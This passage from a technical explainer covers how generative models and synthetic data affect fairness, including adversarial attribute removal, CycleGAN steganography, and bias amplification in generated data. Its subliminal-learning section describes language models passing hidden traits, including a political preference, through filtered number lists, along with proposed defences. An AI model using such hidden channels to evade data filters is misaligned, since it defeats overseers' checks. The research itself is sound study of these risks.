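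The blending stage is meant to reach this ideal. Wang and colleagues report that the average entropy of the ResNet's predictions rose from 0.2 to 0.81 bits across the ten attributes, where 1 bit is the maximum. But entropy measures how uncertain the predictions are, and uncertain predictions can still be correct. For photos of men, the average probability of "male" fell from 98.1% to 62.0%. For photos of women, it rose from 4.5% to 38.8%. If every photo had these average values, the predictions would have an entropy of about 0.96 bits, yet a cut-off at 50% would classify every photo correctly. Individual photos vary, so the actual accuracy would be lower. Still, for all eight attributes in the main results, both averages stayed on their original side of 50%.

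The ResNet was also a weaker attacker than it could have been, because it was trained on unedited photos. An attacker could run the editor on photos with known attributes and train a classifier on the output. That classifier could learn to detect traces the editor leaves, such as the light make-up on men.

### Training a fresh attacker

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested removal in this stricter way. It used text and no GAN, but the training follows the same principle as FairGAN's. An encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier uses those numbers for a harmless task, such as deciding whether the tweet's mood is positive or negative. The adversary tries to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same numbers. The race labels came from an earlier model that combined the author's location with the words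 in the tweet, so the language was unusually revealing of race.

The datasets were balanced, so guessing gives 50%. During training, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about that level and stayed there. After 50 epochs it was 49.0% for race in the mood task, which looks like complete removal. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%. They repeated the test for other tasks and attributes, where "mention" means predicting whether a tweet addresses another user:

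| Task and protected attribute | Attacker's accuracy with no adversary in training | With the standard adversary | With the best stronger adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | not reported |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 54.1% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 53.2% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but the standard adversary removed little about gender or age. An accuracy of 63.1% corresponds to at least 0.05 bits of information about the author's race per tweet, and up to 26% of tweets could reveal it completely.

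The gap between adversary and attacker arises because the encoder keeps changing to defeat the current adversary, which may not have time to find the traces that remain. The attacker works on a frozen encoder and has no such time limit. Elazar and Goldberg found that an attacker could recover the attributes even from the encoder's own training tweets, with accuracies of 58% to 64%, so the leak isn't just a failure to generalize to new tweets. Rare words seem to be part of the reason, since the tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than the others, and the encoder had received few updates for those words.

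The results in the last column of the table come from three remedies: larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversary's loss, and ensembles of up to five adversaries that start from different random values. None of them was best for every attribute, and each could backfire. Tripling the weight raised the attacker's accuracy on race in the mood task from 56.0% to 60.2%, and multiplying the weight by five left the mood classifier guessing. With ten adversaries, the model could not learn the main task. When race and mood were correlated in the training data, as protected attributes and labels usually are in practice, the attacker's accuracy was 60.6% against the standard adversary and 58.6% against an ensemble of five.

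A year later, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, found that the attacker for the mention task generalised poorly to new tweets, even from the same source, because it had relied on correlations specific to one sample of data. An attacker also failed to generalise when the encoder had been trained without an adversary. The mention results are therefore weaker evidence about new people. This matters less for the mood task, where Elazar and Goldberg had tried 166,000 tweets that played no part in the adversarial training and found a higher accuracy of 59.7%. A leak that exists only in a published dataset also still matters if the aim is to protect the people in it.

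The problem also appears outside text. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding sex, tissue and data source from an adversary. They updated the adversary five times in every training step to make it strong, and its loss suggested that the encoder was suppressing these attributes. But a logistic regression, a far simpler model than the adversary, later recovered considerable information about them. Weighting the adversary more heavily usually reduced the leak, though not steadily, and never removed it.

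### A photograph stored inside a map

An editor's training can also reward it for keeping information that it appears to discard. CycleGAN, an image translator, learns to convert between two kinds of image without matched examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photos and 1,000 street maps. One generator, F, turns photos into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photos. Discriminators check that the output looks realistic, and a cycle consistency loss penalises any difference between an image and its reconstruction:

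$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|.$$

To get a perfect score on a photo x, G must rebuild the photo from the map alone. A real map lacks the information for this, since photos with different roof colours and trees can correspond to the same map. Even so, the reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals. In one case, the map showed a white roof with black dots as plain grey, and G still restored the dots.

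The map still contained the missing details, as tiny variations in brightness from pixel to pixel. Chu and colleagues made them visible by strongly increasing the local contrast. They also added random noise to the maps and measured how much the reconstructed photo changed. Noise with a standard deviation of 3/256, or about three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image, was enough to change the reconstruction almost as much as any noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

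The signal was organised enough to be edited. Chu and colleagues pasted a tree into a field in the photo and recorded how the map changed, then repeated this with a tree elsewhere. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photo with both trees. Chu and colleagues compare the training process to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a tiny change to an input to force a network to give a chosen output. Here the two generators learn together, so G becomes more sensitive to the changes that F makes.

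StarGAN's cycle consistency loss creates a similar incentive, because any trace of the removed beard's shape or the original hair colour in the edited image helps the generator rebuild the original face. The discriminator limits such traces only if it can detect them.

Because the signal in the maps was faint and fine-grained, a filter can target it. Filtering during training is better than cleaning up afterwards, because it removes the reward for storing the information in the first place. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, compared three filters on a CycleGAN that turns drawn outlines of cell nuclei into artificial microscope images. Without a filter, the generator sometimes left nuclei out of the picture and stored their positions in the hidden signal, so a model trained on the images learned from labels for nuclei that were not visible. Utz and colleagues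 applied each filter to the generated images before calculating the cycle consistency loss. They then trained a model to find nuclei in the synthetic images and tested it on real ones. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, where a match required the overlap between predicted and real nuclei to be at least 75% of their combined area:

| Filter during training | Varied dataset | More uniform dataset |
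|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 77.3 |
| Removing the finest half of the detail | 67.4 | 85.7 |
| Denoising network | 62.4 | 82.6 |
| Adding random noise | 44.5 | 61.1 |

Removing fine detail worked best by this measure, and Utz and colleagues no longer observed the hidden signal in the resulting images. The denoising network left some of it. Adding random noise appeared to remove the signal but made training unstable, with a standard deviation of 36 points across runs on the varied dataset.

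These filters work because the researchers knew where to look for the leak. Neither editing nor filtering can add information about the original, so a filter never makes a leak larger. But a filter that removes fine detail leaves coarse traces, such as a hairstyle or the shape of a jaw. Chu and colleagues' JPEG result also covers only one decoder, the generator G, which was never trained on compressed maps. A decoder trained on them might recover part of what G could not.

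### Traits that pass through filtered data

Cloud and colleagues found that data generated by a language model can look clean and still pass on a trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and then had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing everything except correctly formatted numbers, they trained a second model, the student, on the lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the teacher's far more often than it had before training.

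van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with publicly available models and extended it to politicians. After training on 10,000 lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B named Trump in about 78% of its answers. After training on lists from a neutral teacher, it did so in about 0.06%.

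Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to distinguish lists by a panda-loving teacher from neutral ones. Its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance, and they concluded that the two sets of lists were not meaningfully separable. But when students trained on two sets of data behave differently, the sets must differ in some way that the logistic regression missed. The logistic regression classifies one list at a time, whereas the student learns from thousands. A single toss can't show that a coin lands heads 51% of the time, but 10,000 tosses will give about 5,100 heads, two standard deviations above the 5,000 expected from a fair coin.

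Stricter content checks do not solve the problem. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) had the teacher paraphrase ordinary text and kept only faithful paraphrases. A preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the animal, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight of its new tasks after filtering with both fixed rules and a language model, but the strength varied widely. In a summarising task, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

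Researchers disagree about how far this extends. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. A student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the same instruction preceded the test question, but in only 12.9% without it. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

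Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found the effect without LoRA, when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a model far smaller than Qwen2.5-7B. So LoRA is not necessary in every model, although Nief and colleagues may still be right about the larger ones. Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student have to be versions of the same model. They counted the students whose preference exceeded that of every control student, and measured by how many percentage points those students exceeded their own matched control:

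| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four rates are well above chance, so transfer does not require a shared origin, though a shared origin makes a very large difference. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

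Number frequencies alone carried part of the signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher's lists began with each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so in OLMo the signal depended more on the order of the numbers or on how they related to the prompt.

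Inspecting fair synthetic data one record at a time can miss a pattern that a model learns from all the records together. The comparison is limited because the trait in these experiments belongs to the teacher, whereas a protected attribute belongs to the person each record describes. The student is also usually closely related to the teacher, while a bank that trains a decision tree on a GAN's output uses a completely different kind of model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method that detects and blocks the transfer without harming performance on the task. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* suggests recording which model generated the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

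### Recoverable information and used information

Information that an attacker can recover may have no effect on a model's decisions. A chest X-ray usually reveals the patient's sex, but a model that looks for fluid in the lungs may not use it. Complete removal of an attribute guarantees demographic parity in the population concerned, but parity can also hold when the attribute is still recoverable, so an attacker's success does not prove that the model is unfair.

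Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models on the Adult data and on images of handwritten digits for *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021). In the digit images, the protected attribute was usually the background colour. They then froze each trained model and trained a new classifier to predict the protected attribute from the model's internal features. The methods designed for fairness generally made fairer predictions than ordinary networks, but in many cases their features contained more information about the protected attribute. Reddy and colleagues suggest that these methods succeed mainly because their loss functions balance the groups, rather than because they remove the information.

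Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, go further and argue that removal is the wrong goal. If a disease is more common in one group, features that help diagnose it also help predict the group, so removing all trace of the group also removes information useful for diagnosis. They also found that most well-known methods fail to remove the group information. They think the benefits reported in earlier studies probably came from this failure, since complete removal would have done more harm.

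To test complete removal, Parikh and colleagues used a normalizing flow, a network whose output probabilities can be calculated exactly, because it was the only method that worked. On the Adult dataset, it reduced their measure of how well new attackers could identify the group from 0.93 to 0.58. The gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions fell from 0.40 to 0.04, as the theory predicts, but the gap in error rates, which equality of odds is meant to close, grew from 0.28 to 0.40. When they hid the group only among people with the same outcome, the gap in error rates fell to 0.08, but the gap in positive predictions was still 0.17.

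So an attacker's accuracy is a poor measure of fairness for a model that already exists. It is better to test that model's decisions on real people. This argument is weaker for a published dataset, because one user's model may use information that another's does not. The argument does not apply when the attribute was edited out to keep it secret, because recovering it is the harm. Reddy and colleagues show that predictions can be made fairer without removing the attribute, but they also warn that using the same features for a new task can still lead to biased treatment.

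## Can a GAN balance under-represented groups, or does it make the imbalance worse?

A model may also perform badly for a group because its training data contain too few of the group's members. If 95% of a hospital's patients are white, a model can reach high average accuracy while learning little about the other 5%. The simplest remedy is to duplicate the few records, but copies add no variation, and a flexible model may memorise them. SMOTE, a standard alternative, creates new records between an existing record and one of its close neighbours. A GAN could produce more varied records by combining what it learns about a small group with variation it learns from everyone else.

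Collecting more real data would be better, but it isn't always possible. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* that some conditions are too rare and that there are too few experts to label the images. They used diffusion models to fill such gaps.

Generated samples can also weaken a sensitive pattern. If most people with hats in a photo collection also wear glasses, a classifier may use glasses to detect hats. Adding generated pictures of people with only a hat or only glasses makes that shortcut less useful.

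### Pairing images in latent space

Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2021), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, do this with a single GAN trained on biased photos. Every vector z in its latent space produces an image G(z). They generate 10,000 images, label them with ordinary attribute classifiers, and fit two linear functions that predict those labels directly from z:

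$$h_t(z) = w_t^\top z + b_t, \qquad h_g(z) = w_g^\top z + b_g.$$

The first scores the target attribute, such as a hat, and the second the protected attribute, which is glasses in this example. A positive score means that the attribute is present, and both w_t and w_g have length 1. For each z, the method looks for a partner z′ with the same target score and the opposite protected score:

$$h_t(z') = h_t(z), \qquad h_g(z') = -h_g(z).$$

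Moving along w_g would change the protected score, but it would usually change the target score too, because the GAN has learned that hats and glasses go together. The overlap between the two directions is c = w_gᵀw_t. Subtracting it gives a new direction, u = w_g − c w_t. A step along u leaves the target score alone, since w_tᵀu = c − c = 0. It changes the protected score at a rate of w_gᵀu = 1 − c². The protected score has to change by −2h_g(z), so

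$$z' = z - \frac{2\,h_g(z)}{1-c^2}\,\big(w_g - c\,w_t\big).$$

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, with w_t = (1, 0) for hats, w_g = (0.6, 0.8) for glasses and no intercepts. The vector z = (1, 0.5) scores 1 for both. Moving along w_g until the glasses score is −1 leads to (−0.2, −1.1), where the hat score is −0.2, so the hat disappears along with the glasses. The formula instead gives (1, −2), which keeps the hat score at 1 and lowers the glasses score to −1.

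The length of the step is 2|h_g(z)|/√(1 − c²), which grows without limit as the two directions become parallel. For strongly linked attributes, the method may therefore produce latent vectors unlike those the generator received in training, and the resulting images may be poor.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the method on CelebA with gender as the protected attribute. They added 160,000 pairs of generated images to 162,770 real photos and trained a separate classifier for each of 26 target attributes. Both images in a pair get the label that an ordinary classifier gives the first one. The table shows the gap between men's and women's false negative rates, in percentage points, and the average precision, which summarises accuracy across all thresholds:

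| Target attributes | Gap: real photos only | Gap: with pairs | Average precision: real photos only | Average precision: with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled consistently | 16.7 | 13.9 | 83.9 | 83.0 |
| Labelled by different standards for men and women | 25.7 | 23.4 | 78.6 | 77.8 |
| Labelled inconsistently | 21.5 | 16.5 | 66.3 | 65.2 |

The gap shrank in every row, but the 95% confidence intervals (±3.5 to ±5.2 points) overlap in each. The second row includes attributes such as "young", where the men with that label look older than the women, so a single direction doesn't fit both sexes. When Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each sex, the gap for these attributes fell from 21.4 to 17.2 points on validation images, with no loss of precision.

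Adding only the first image of each pair, without its partner, gave a gap of 19.7 points on the validation images, compared with 16.1 for full pairs. It also made all three fairness measures worse than using no generated images at all. The benefit of full pairs therefore came from the balance between partners.

The advantage over methods without a generator is small. For attributes with low or moderate skew between men and women, the pairs left a gap of 6.0 points, compared with 7.0 for a classifier with separate outputs for each sex. For strongly skewed attributes, the pairs left a much larger gap than the classifier, 23.9 points compared with 14.9. Reweighting the real photos left an average gap of 5.7 points across all attributes, compared with 16.7 for the pairs, but it lowered average precision from 81.5 to 79.6 and reversed the direction of the bias.

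### Adding patients to hospital records

Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*, used a GAN to add synthetic patients from an under-represented group. They used the intensive care records of 7,535 people, of whom 3,343 had acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure) and 4,192 had sepsis. Only 395 of the hypotension patients were Black.

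CA-GAN is a conditional Wasserstein GAN that generates series of patient measurements over time. It learns from all the patients, with ethnicity as the condition, and then generates synthetic records of Black patients until the two groups are the same size. An earlier Wasserstein GAN that learned only from the smaller group produced records that hardly overlapped with the real ones. CA-GAN can learn general relationships from the white majority, such as how blood pressure readings move together, but it may also carry over relationships that do not hold for Black patients.

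The fairness test used only the sepsis data. A random forest predicted whether a patient's last lactate reading would exceed a clinical threshold, and Marchesi and colleagues tested it on real patients whom the generator had never received:

| Training data | AUROC, Black patients | AUROC, white patients | AUROC, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.569 | 0.652 | 0.611 |
| Real plus generated Black patients | 0.620 | 0.643 | 0.629 |

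The gap between the groups fell from about eight points to about two (p = 0.024). The slight loss for white patients is within the variation between runs. This is good evidence that generated records can help real people, although an AUROC of 0.62 is still weak. It doesn't show that a GAN was necessary, because the test did not include duplicated records or SMOTE. On the sepsis data, SMOTE reproduced the distributions of individual variables about as well as CA-GAN did.

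In a second experiment, Marchesi and colleagues created an imbalance by removing 80% of the women from the sepsis data. They trained CA-GAN on the remaining data and used its output to train a model that forecasts women's readings. The model's median error across variables was 3.19, close to the 3.29 of a model trained on the complete real data and well below the 4.78 of one trained on the reduced data. The variables have different units, so these medians are only a rough summary.

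Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedEqualizer*, add generated records at an earlier stage, to the data from which a GAN will learn. Their source is MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients who are 71% white, 8% Black and 2% Asian. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find every combination of sex, race and age band with fewer than 150 patients.
2. Generate extra records for each of these subgroups.
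3. Discard records that look unlike the real data, and reject any batch that a simple classifier can easily distinguish from real patients.
4. Add the remaining records to the real ones, retrain the GAN on the enlarged dataset and generate the final synthetic data.

They then compared each subgroup's share of the synthetic data with its share of the original hospital data. A subgroup counts as equitably represented if its share is within roughly 10% of the original, and as highly under-represented if it is below 80% of the original. The table gives the number of subgroups in each category:

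| Generator | Equitable: before | Equitable: after | Highly under-represented: before | Highly under-represented: after | Highly over-represented: before | Highly over-represented: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 31 | 44 | 25 | 12 | 17 | 14 |
| HealthGAN | 25 | 47 | 24 | 13 | 26 | 15 |
| CTGAN | 22 | 31 | 21 | 16 | 32 | 26 |

(For HealthGAN's equitable subgroups after the repair, Salarian and colleagues also give a figure of 38.)

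All three generators improved, probably because the extra records offset the GANs' tendency to lose small subgroups. A GAN that copied the enlarged dataset faithfully would have given those subgroups too large a share, because the comparison is with the original hospital data. Two of the generators could not take a subgroup as a condition, so the procedure trained a separate GAN for each subgroup, on fewer than 150 real patients. Salarian and colleagues measured only the subgroups' shares and did not test whether a model trained on the data serves these patients better.

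### Why a GAN can lose small groups

Small groups are especially vulnerable to mode collapse, in which a generator fails to produce some kinds of record. The generator learns only from the discriminator's scores for the generator's own records. If it produces no records of elderly Asian women, the discriminator may learn to score such records as real, but the generator can't learn from that score because none of its records receive it. The generator will start to produce them only if the discriminator also raises its scores for similar records that the generator already makes.

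Omitting a small group also costs the generator little. Suppose a group makes up a share ε of the data and looks nothing like the rest, and the generator omits it but copies everyone else perfectly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated data is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\varepsilon)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon/2} + \varepsilon\log 2 - \log\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\right] \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\log 2.$$

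The divergence can be at most log 2. Omitting a group with a 20% share adds about 11% of that maximum, and omitting one with a 2% share adds about 1%. The discriminator also trains on small batches. In a batch of 64 real records, a group with a 1% share is absent about half the time.

In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) tested whether GANs trained on skewed data make minorities rarer in their output than in the data. They collected 17,245 headshots of engineering professors from American university websites and trained several GANs on them. Online workers then classified 50 real photos and 150 images from each of two GANs, DCGAN and ProGAN. DCGAN was popular because it needs little compute, while ProGAN produces better images and is less prone to mode collapse.

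About 20% of the real photos had mostly feminine features, compared with 6.7% of DCGAN's images. The share of non-white faces fell from 24% to 1.3% (two of 150 images) with DCGAN and to 11.3% with ProGAN. The workers agreed less about DCGAN's female and non-white faces than about its male and white ones, which suggests that the minority faces were also less clear.

In a larger test, Jain and colleagues ran a commercial face classifier on 5,000 images from each source. It classified 16.5% of the real photos as female, compared with 11.8% of DCGAN's images and 3.9% of those from AdaGAN, a variant designed to prevent mode collapse. AdaGAN's images were poor, and the classifier could not assign a sex to 11.8% of them. ProGAN's share was only 1.7 percentage points below the real photos' share. Jain and colleagues call this drop significant, but their p-value of 0.09 is above the usual threshold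 of 0.05. The extent to which a minority shrinks therefore depends heavily on the GAN, and GANs that produce better images seem to cause smaller losses.

In tests, tabular GANs showed a different pattern. Before the repair, highly over-represented subgroups outnumbered highly under-represented ones in data from two of the three generators Salarian and colleagues tested, HealthGAN and CTGAN. CTGAN produced too few white survivors, especially older women, and far too many Black men who had died. CTGAN gives rare categories extra weight during training, which may explain part of this. So tabular GANs don't always shrink small groups, but they often get the sizes of those groups wrong.

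GANs can also strengthen a correlation while losing rare details. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, studied photos of moles and skin cancers. In some of these photos, the equipment leaves a dark frame around the lesion. Frames appeared in 25.1% of the real malignant images and 5.7% of the benign ones, a gap of 19 points. In images from GANs trained separately on each class, the gap was 30 points, and the frames on benign moles were barely visible. Short, shaved hair fell from 96 cases in 2,000 real photos to 20 in the generated ones.

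A more biased set of images did not always make the classifier more biased. Mikołajczyk and colleagues added 15,000 generated malignant images to the training data, then pasted frames into 7,530 test photos and counted how many predictions changed. On average, 129 predictions changed with real training data alone, 59 after adding images from a GAN trained only on malignant lesions, and 223 after adding images from a conditional GAN. The count for real data varied widely across the five frames they tried, so the improvement is less certain than the averages suggest.

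### Small samples, limited models and added noise

Even a generator that keeps every group at its correct size may describe some groups less accurately than others. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, propose a way to measure this. Let D be the real training data, D̃ the synthetic data and D′ₖ a set of real test records from group k. A function f turns a dataset into something useful, such as a classifier, and u measures how well the result works for a group. The synthetic data treat groups k and s alike, within a tolerance τ, if

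$$\Big|\big[u(f(\tilde D), D'_k) - u(f(D), D'_k)\big] - \big[u(f(\tilde D), D'_s) - u(f(D), D'_s)\big]\Big| \le \tau.$$

Each bracket is the change for one group when synthetic data replace real data. For example, if the switch lowers a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 88% for white people and from 80% to 70% for Black people, the losses are two and ten points, so the disparity is eight points. This excludes the ten-point gap that existed before the switch, so a perfect copy of biased data would have a disparity of zero.

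Andrey and colleagues distinguish several causes of unequal quality. A small sample gives less reliable estimates, and a simple model may not be able to represent the relationships within a group. Noise a generator adds to protect privacy can also affect groups unequally, and it often disadvantages small ones. They tested these causes on graphical models, which are marginals-based generators like MST, and not on GANs. Graphical models are useful for this because the experimenter knows exactly which relationships each one can represent.

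In artificial data with two groups, reducing one group's share from 50% to 10% made its synthetic records less accurate than the other group's with every method. Giving one group's data more complicated relationships put that group at a disadvantage when the model was too simple to represent them. The two effects added up when one group was both small and complicated. AIM, a flexible method, could represent both groups, but it seems to have selected a structure that suited the majority and was too simple for the minority.

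One remedy is to fit a separate model for each group. Andrey and colleagues tried this on American census data covering about 490,000 people, with roughly ten times as many white as Black people. The table gives their results for men, without privacy noise. The distance measures how much real and synthetic data differ over pairs of columns, on a scale from 0 to 100. The AUROC loss is how many points lower an income classifier scores when trained on synthetic data instead of real data.

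| Generator | Distance, white men | Distance, Black men | AUROC loss, white men | AUROC loss, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one model for everyone | 3.17 | 12.03 | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| AIM, one model per group | 1.55 | 2.98 | 0.68 | 1.41 |
| MST, one model for everyone | 7.55 | 16.04 | 7.94 | 8.02 |
| MST, one model per group | 4.81 | 6.91 | 7.29 | 16.17 |

Separate models brought the synthetic data much closer to the real data, especially for Black men. But for Black men, they did not reduce the AUROC loss with AIM and doubled it with MST. Data that resemble a group more closely on average may still lack the relationships a classifier needs.

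CA-GAN's results support shared training, while these distances support separate models, but the two datasets contain very different numbers of Black people. The census data include tens of thousands, enough to fit a detailed model, whereas the hypotension data include 395.

### When the model learns to recognise synthetic images

Generated samples can fail even when they are realistic and correctly balanced, because a model may learn to tell them apart from real ones. Suppose a photo collection contains 1,000 men, of whom 900 smile, and 1,000 women, of whom 100 smile. A developer adds 800 synthetic smiling women and 800 synthetic men who aren't smiling. Each combination of sex and expression now has 900 images, so sex no longer predicts smiling.

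But sex and the source of the image (real or synthetic) together still predict smiling. All the synthetic women smile, and 90% of the real women do not. For men, the pattern is reversed. A model that can detect traces of the generator can predict "smiling" for synthetic women and real men, and "not smiling" for everyone else. It will be right for 3,400 of the 3,600 images, or 94%, without using any information about the mouth. On new photos, which are all real, it will predict that men smile and women don't.

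Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove in *From Fake to Real* that no addition of synthetic images can rule out a model using the group to predict the label. Adding images leaves the real ones unchanged, so among the real images the label still depends on the group. A model that can tell real images from synthetic ones can therefore keep using the group to predict the label for the real ones. This also applies to Ramaswamy and colleagues' pairs, where sex and the target label are independent among the synthetic images but not among the real ones.

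The proposed repair keeps the two kinds of image apart:

1. Train the model on a balanced set of synthetic images only.
2. Continue training the same model on the real images only.

In each stage, all the images come from the same source, so traces of the generator cannot help the model predict the label. The generated images came from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates pictures from text, so the developer could request any combination directly. The same argument applies to any generator that leaves detectable traces, including a GAN.

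Qraitem and colleagues tested the repair on three datasets. One contains dogs and birds whose typical backgrounds give them away, such as big dogs outdoors and small dogs indoors. The table shows the accuracy on real photos for the worst group, meaning the combination of animal and background with the lowest accuracy, and the average over all groups:

| Training data | Worst group | Average over groups |
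|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Synthetic images only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Real images plus a balanced synthetic set, mixed | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Real images with synthetic ones filling the gaps, mixed | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Real images first, then synthetic | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Synthetic images first, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

Mixing helped considerably, but two-stage training added another 13 points for the worst group. Heat maps of the image regions behind the predictions support the explanation. The two-stage model relied on the dog, whereas the models trained on mixed data sometimes relied on the generator's mistakes, such as a paw with three toes.

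Balance accounts for only part of the gain. On a set of celebrity faces, the worst group's accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images, 69.6% when the first stage used synthetic images with the same bias as the real ones, and 82.3% when the synthetic images were balanced. Almost half the improvement therefore came from the extra training alone. The second stage can also teach the model the bias again, because the real images are still as biased as before. Qraitem and colleagues recommend combining the two-stage method with an ordinary correction such as resampling, which added about three points to the worst group's accuracy on average.

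### Training on generated data again and again

If people publish generated data, later generators may be trained on it and repeat the same errors. Suppose each generator produces a minority group at 80% of its share in the training data, and the next generator is trained only on that output. A group that starts at 10% would fall to about 1% after ten rounds. Keeping real data in the mix would greatly limit this decline. If half of each training set were the original real data, the group's share of the training data would settle at about 8.3%.

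Wyllie and colleagues studied such feedback loops in 2024. According to Andrey and colleagues, earlier work on repeated cycles showed that generated data can introduce unfairness even when the original data are unbiased.

In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) simulated repeatedly adding generated images to a training dataset. In each round, they trained a new generator on the current dataset, added its images and trained several image classifiers on the result. They kept the real data but only the last three rounds of generated images, and filtered out the worst generated images. They used GANs to generate coloured digits and small photos of everyday objects for ten rounds, and Stable Diffusion to generate larger photos for four.

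Bias did not grow steadily in any of the three tests:

- **Coloured digits.** Accuracy and the average gaps between colours improved slightly for most classifiers, even when the original colours were unevenly distributed. Results for the worst groups varied more. One large network, VGG-19, improved on them when the colours started out balanced but became much worse when they did not.
- **Small photos.** Accuracy fell, by up to 20% for the smallest network, while the gaps in true positive rates between subgroups narrowed for all the networks trained from scratch. Networks that had already learned from another large dataset deteriorated faster, and more of them became less fair.
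- **Larger photos.** Accuracy generally fell over the rounds, but the classifiers relied less on the background and more on the object itself.

The narrower gaps in the small photos may be partly due to the general fall in accuracy. The GAN's images in that test were very unlike the real ones, so they may have acted as noise and weakened both useful and harmful patterns.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that bias is multiplied by a factor in each round, so it grows when the factor is above one and shrinks when it is below. The factor depends on the bias in the dataset, the quality and balance of the generated images, and how well the classifier resists bias. They describe this as a conjecture and do not estimate its constants, so it can't yet be used to predict whether bias will grow or shrink in a particular loop. The subgroups in their tests were colours and types of object, and a loop with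 human groups might behave differently.

### Diversity without new people

A balanced synthetic dataset can mislead people about whom it represents. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, call this diversity-washing, which means answering a valid criticism of a dataset's representation only superficially. Their concern grew out of an evaluation of facial recognition that used synthetic faces. They argue that the diversity of real faces often comes from cultural practices whose own meaning numbers cannot capture. A developer could generate equal numbers of faces in every skin tone and still miss much of how people in those groups look.

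The numbers can then make a system look credible even though it works badly for the people they appear to include. Whitney and Norman add that developers who generate faces may avoid asking anyone for consent. This takes away one of the few ways people can influence a system that affects them. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on improperly collected data, and its power to do so has rested mainly on the lack of consent.

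One reply is that there may be no other data. Ktena and colleagues' argument about rare conditions applies here, since a hospital can't recruit more patients than there are. Whitney and Norman's argument about consent also leaves room for synthetic data generated from records that people have agreed to share. A second reply is that CA-GAN's generated patients improved predictions for real Black patients, which superficial diversity should not do. Marchesi and colleagues nevertheless warn that synthetic data must not discourage efforts to include under-represented groups.

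The second reply works only if the test uses real people. In the facial recognition case, the synthetic faces were the test, so it could not reveal that they were unrepresentative. Setting aside real records for testing is hardest for the groups that need it most. If a hospital reserved a fifth of the 395 Black hypotension patients, it would have 79 people to test on. A measured accuracy of 80% would then have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and generating synthetic patients would not reduce it.

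## Does replacing people's records protect their privacy, and what does that do to fairness?

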